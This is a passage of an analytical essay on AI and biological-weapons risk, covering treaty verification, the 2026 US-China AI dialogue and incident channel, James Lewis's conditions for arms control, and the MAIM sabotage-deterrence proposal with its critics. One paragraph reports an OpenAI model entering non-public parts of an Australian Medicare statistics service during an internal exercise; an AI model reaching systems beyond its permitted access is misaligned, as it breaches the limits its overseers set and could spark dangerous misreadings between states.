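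Trump seemed to reopen the question of verification in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by building "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This reversed the American position, but he did not explain how the system would work. More than a year later, The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had told the working group that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance.

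AI could help inspectors decide where to look by comparing purchases, scientific papers, satellite images and official declarations, and flagging sites where they don't match. In the earlier example, narrowing 2,000 sites to 100 would make inspections twenty times as effective. But like forensic AI, it would have few examples of secret military laboratories to learn from. It would also produce false alarms, which the accused government would see as hostile.

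The hardest part of Trump's promise is getting everyone to trust the system. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept an accusation from the other's AI model if it can't examine that model. A jointly built system might solve that problem, but a government that knew exactly how it worked could learn to evade it. Inspectors would also still need permission to enter buildings, so AI might make verification more efficient without getting it out of the dead zone.

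### James Lewis's three conditions

In August 2026, after scientists reported the first AI-designed bacteriophages, several people called for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. James Lewis (2026) gave three conditions for such an agreement in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, and concluded that the world did not meet them.

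To agree on limits, governments must first see the same danger. In Lewis's account, the Cuban missile crisis led to a generation of arms control agreements because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and feared another. Governments must also agree that the danger needs a joint response. Lewis thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously, and that China believed it could manage them without slowing down. Finally, the talks must have few participants. Lewis considered the United Nations too large to start them, and warned that including companies as equals risked turning negotiations into "seminars".

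He also expected bad faith from China, which might negotiate in order to hold back American progress, much as it used to propose limits on conventional arms that covered American weapons but not its own. China would presumably suspect the same motive in American proposals to freeze AI development while the United States is ahead.

Lewis is sceptical that AI has changed the basic calculation, because biological weapons remain unpredictable and may infect the attacker. His supporting claim that nobody has used one, apart from a couple of small attacks by cults, is wrong, since Japan used them widely in China. His conditions are still useful, because they don't depend on that claim. They also suggest that if only a frightening crisis can produce a shared sense of danger, governments may not agree on limits until after the kind of event the limits should prevent.

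### What the 2026 summits produced

The September summit met some of Lewis's conditions better than he had expected. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but reported no major breakthroughs. The talks involved only two countries, and their leaders took part personally.

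The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had chosen that term, while China's foreign ministry called it an AI dialogue. Neither account mentions biological weapons, and the two sides did not limit what either may build. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), an expert discussion, listed Taiwan and competition over technology among the questions the meeting left unresolved.

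Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that American companies must stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Paxton's spillover requires this mix of reassurance and exclusion, and a Chinese listener could reasonably give more weight to the exclusion.

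A rule about human involvement would do little to prevent the crises that worry biosecurity experts, because a human would almost certainly decide whether to retaliate for an outbreak anyway. The danger is that this person would be misinformed. The incident channel is more relevant, because it would give the leaders an agreed way to ask each other what had happened. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

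One such failure has already affected a health system. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia is an American ally, and the direct effects were minor. If an American model broke into China's disease-monitoring network during an unexplained outbreak, China might think the United States was preparing a biological attack or trying to hide one. An American message sent within an hour to admit the mistake could be very valuable, but whether China believed it would depend on how the channel had worked before.

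Russia is not part of the dialogue, although it faces the most inherited suspicion of having a biological programme and makes the loudest accusations. But the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) reports that the three leaders met for over an hour in Shenzhen and discussed nuclear arms. Their governments could do more than any others to make a biological agreement meaningful, though by Lewis's reasoning, adding Russia would make one harder to reach.

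### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

If governments can't agree on limits, they might enforce them on each other by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a system they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate or endanger all the others, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it got that far. Because every state knows this, none should make a bid for sole control.

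The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference that spoils a model's training. If that failed, a state could target the data centres or their power supply with cyberattacks and eventually missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it safer by stating in advance what would trigger which response, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough of each other's projects to avoid mistakes.

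MAIM deters mainly by denial, because it threatens to make the rival's project fail, whereas MAD deters by punishment. Denial deters a state only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose winning the AI race would be worth 100 to a state and its project costs 20. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the state still expects to gain 50 − 20 = 30, so it goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to deter it. In the earlier nuclear examples, a 1 percent chance of retaliation was enough because the loss was so much greater.

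Fear of biological weapons could strengthen the arrangement. Most governments would understand a warning not to build AI for designing diseases, whereas a ban on "superintelligence" would be vague. A threat to enforce that warning would also be easier to believe, since a state might well take risks to stop a weapon that could kill its population. The great powers also share an interest in keeping such systems from terrorists, which Hendrycks and his co-authors see as a basis for cooperation.

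But whatever makes the threat more believable also makes an attack more likely. Imagine a state that sees some chance, h, that its rival will use a lead in AI to carry out a biological attack costing 1,000. Sabotage would prevent this half the time, but has a 3 percent chance of starting a war that would also cost 1,000. It is worthwhile only if

0.5 × h × 1,000 > 30

which means that h must be above 6 percent. At 2 percent the threat is not believable, and at 10 percent the state has a reason to carry it out. If Paxton is right, h could rise from 2 to 10 percent because of political speeches and chip restrictions, without any change in the rival's biology.

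Biology also makes it harder to separate dangerous AI projects from acceptable ones, as MAIM requires. A rival might accept that a giant project to automate AI research is dangerous, but models with virology capabilities are also useful for vaccines and are spreading through civilian science. A university and a nonprofit institute led the work on the AI-designed bacteriophages. Destroying a few large data centres would not remove abilities that smaller systems already have, and copies of existing models would survive. The attacker would bear most of the risk of war and might only delay the next generation of models.

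Critics had raised similar objections to MAIM without focusing on biology. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and whether attacks could reliably stop an AI project without provoking dangerous escalation. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe each other's progress well enough. A state might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or imagine one and attack for no reason. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

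Arnold's objection is more serious for biology. A government trying to detect a dangerous AI project can look for large data centres and their electricity use. To detect an AI-enabled biological programme, it would have to know what a model was doing, who was using it and what happened in a laboratory afterwards. The mistaken strike on al-Shifa shows how a frightened government might fill gaps in that knowledge with false assumptions. Defenders of MAIM can reply that covert sabotage is much milder than a cruise missile. If sabotage had only a 0.5 percent chance of starting a war, it would be worthwhile once h exceeded 1 percent. But states would then have reason to use it often, on weak evidence and against many projects.

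Some of those projects would be defensive, so a state that disabled a rival's biological AI might also disable the systems that detect outbreaks and design vaccines. The rival could not tell whether the saboteur was trying to prevent a biological attack or preparing one, and it would have to decide how to respond while its outbreak detection was down.
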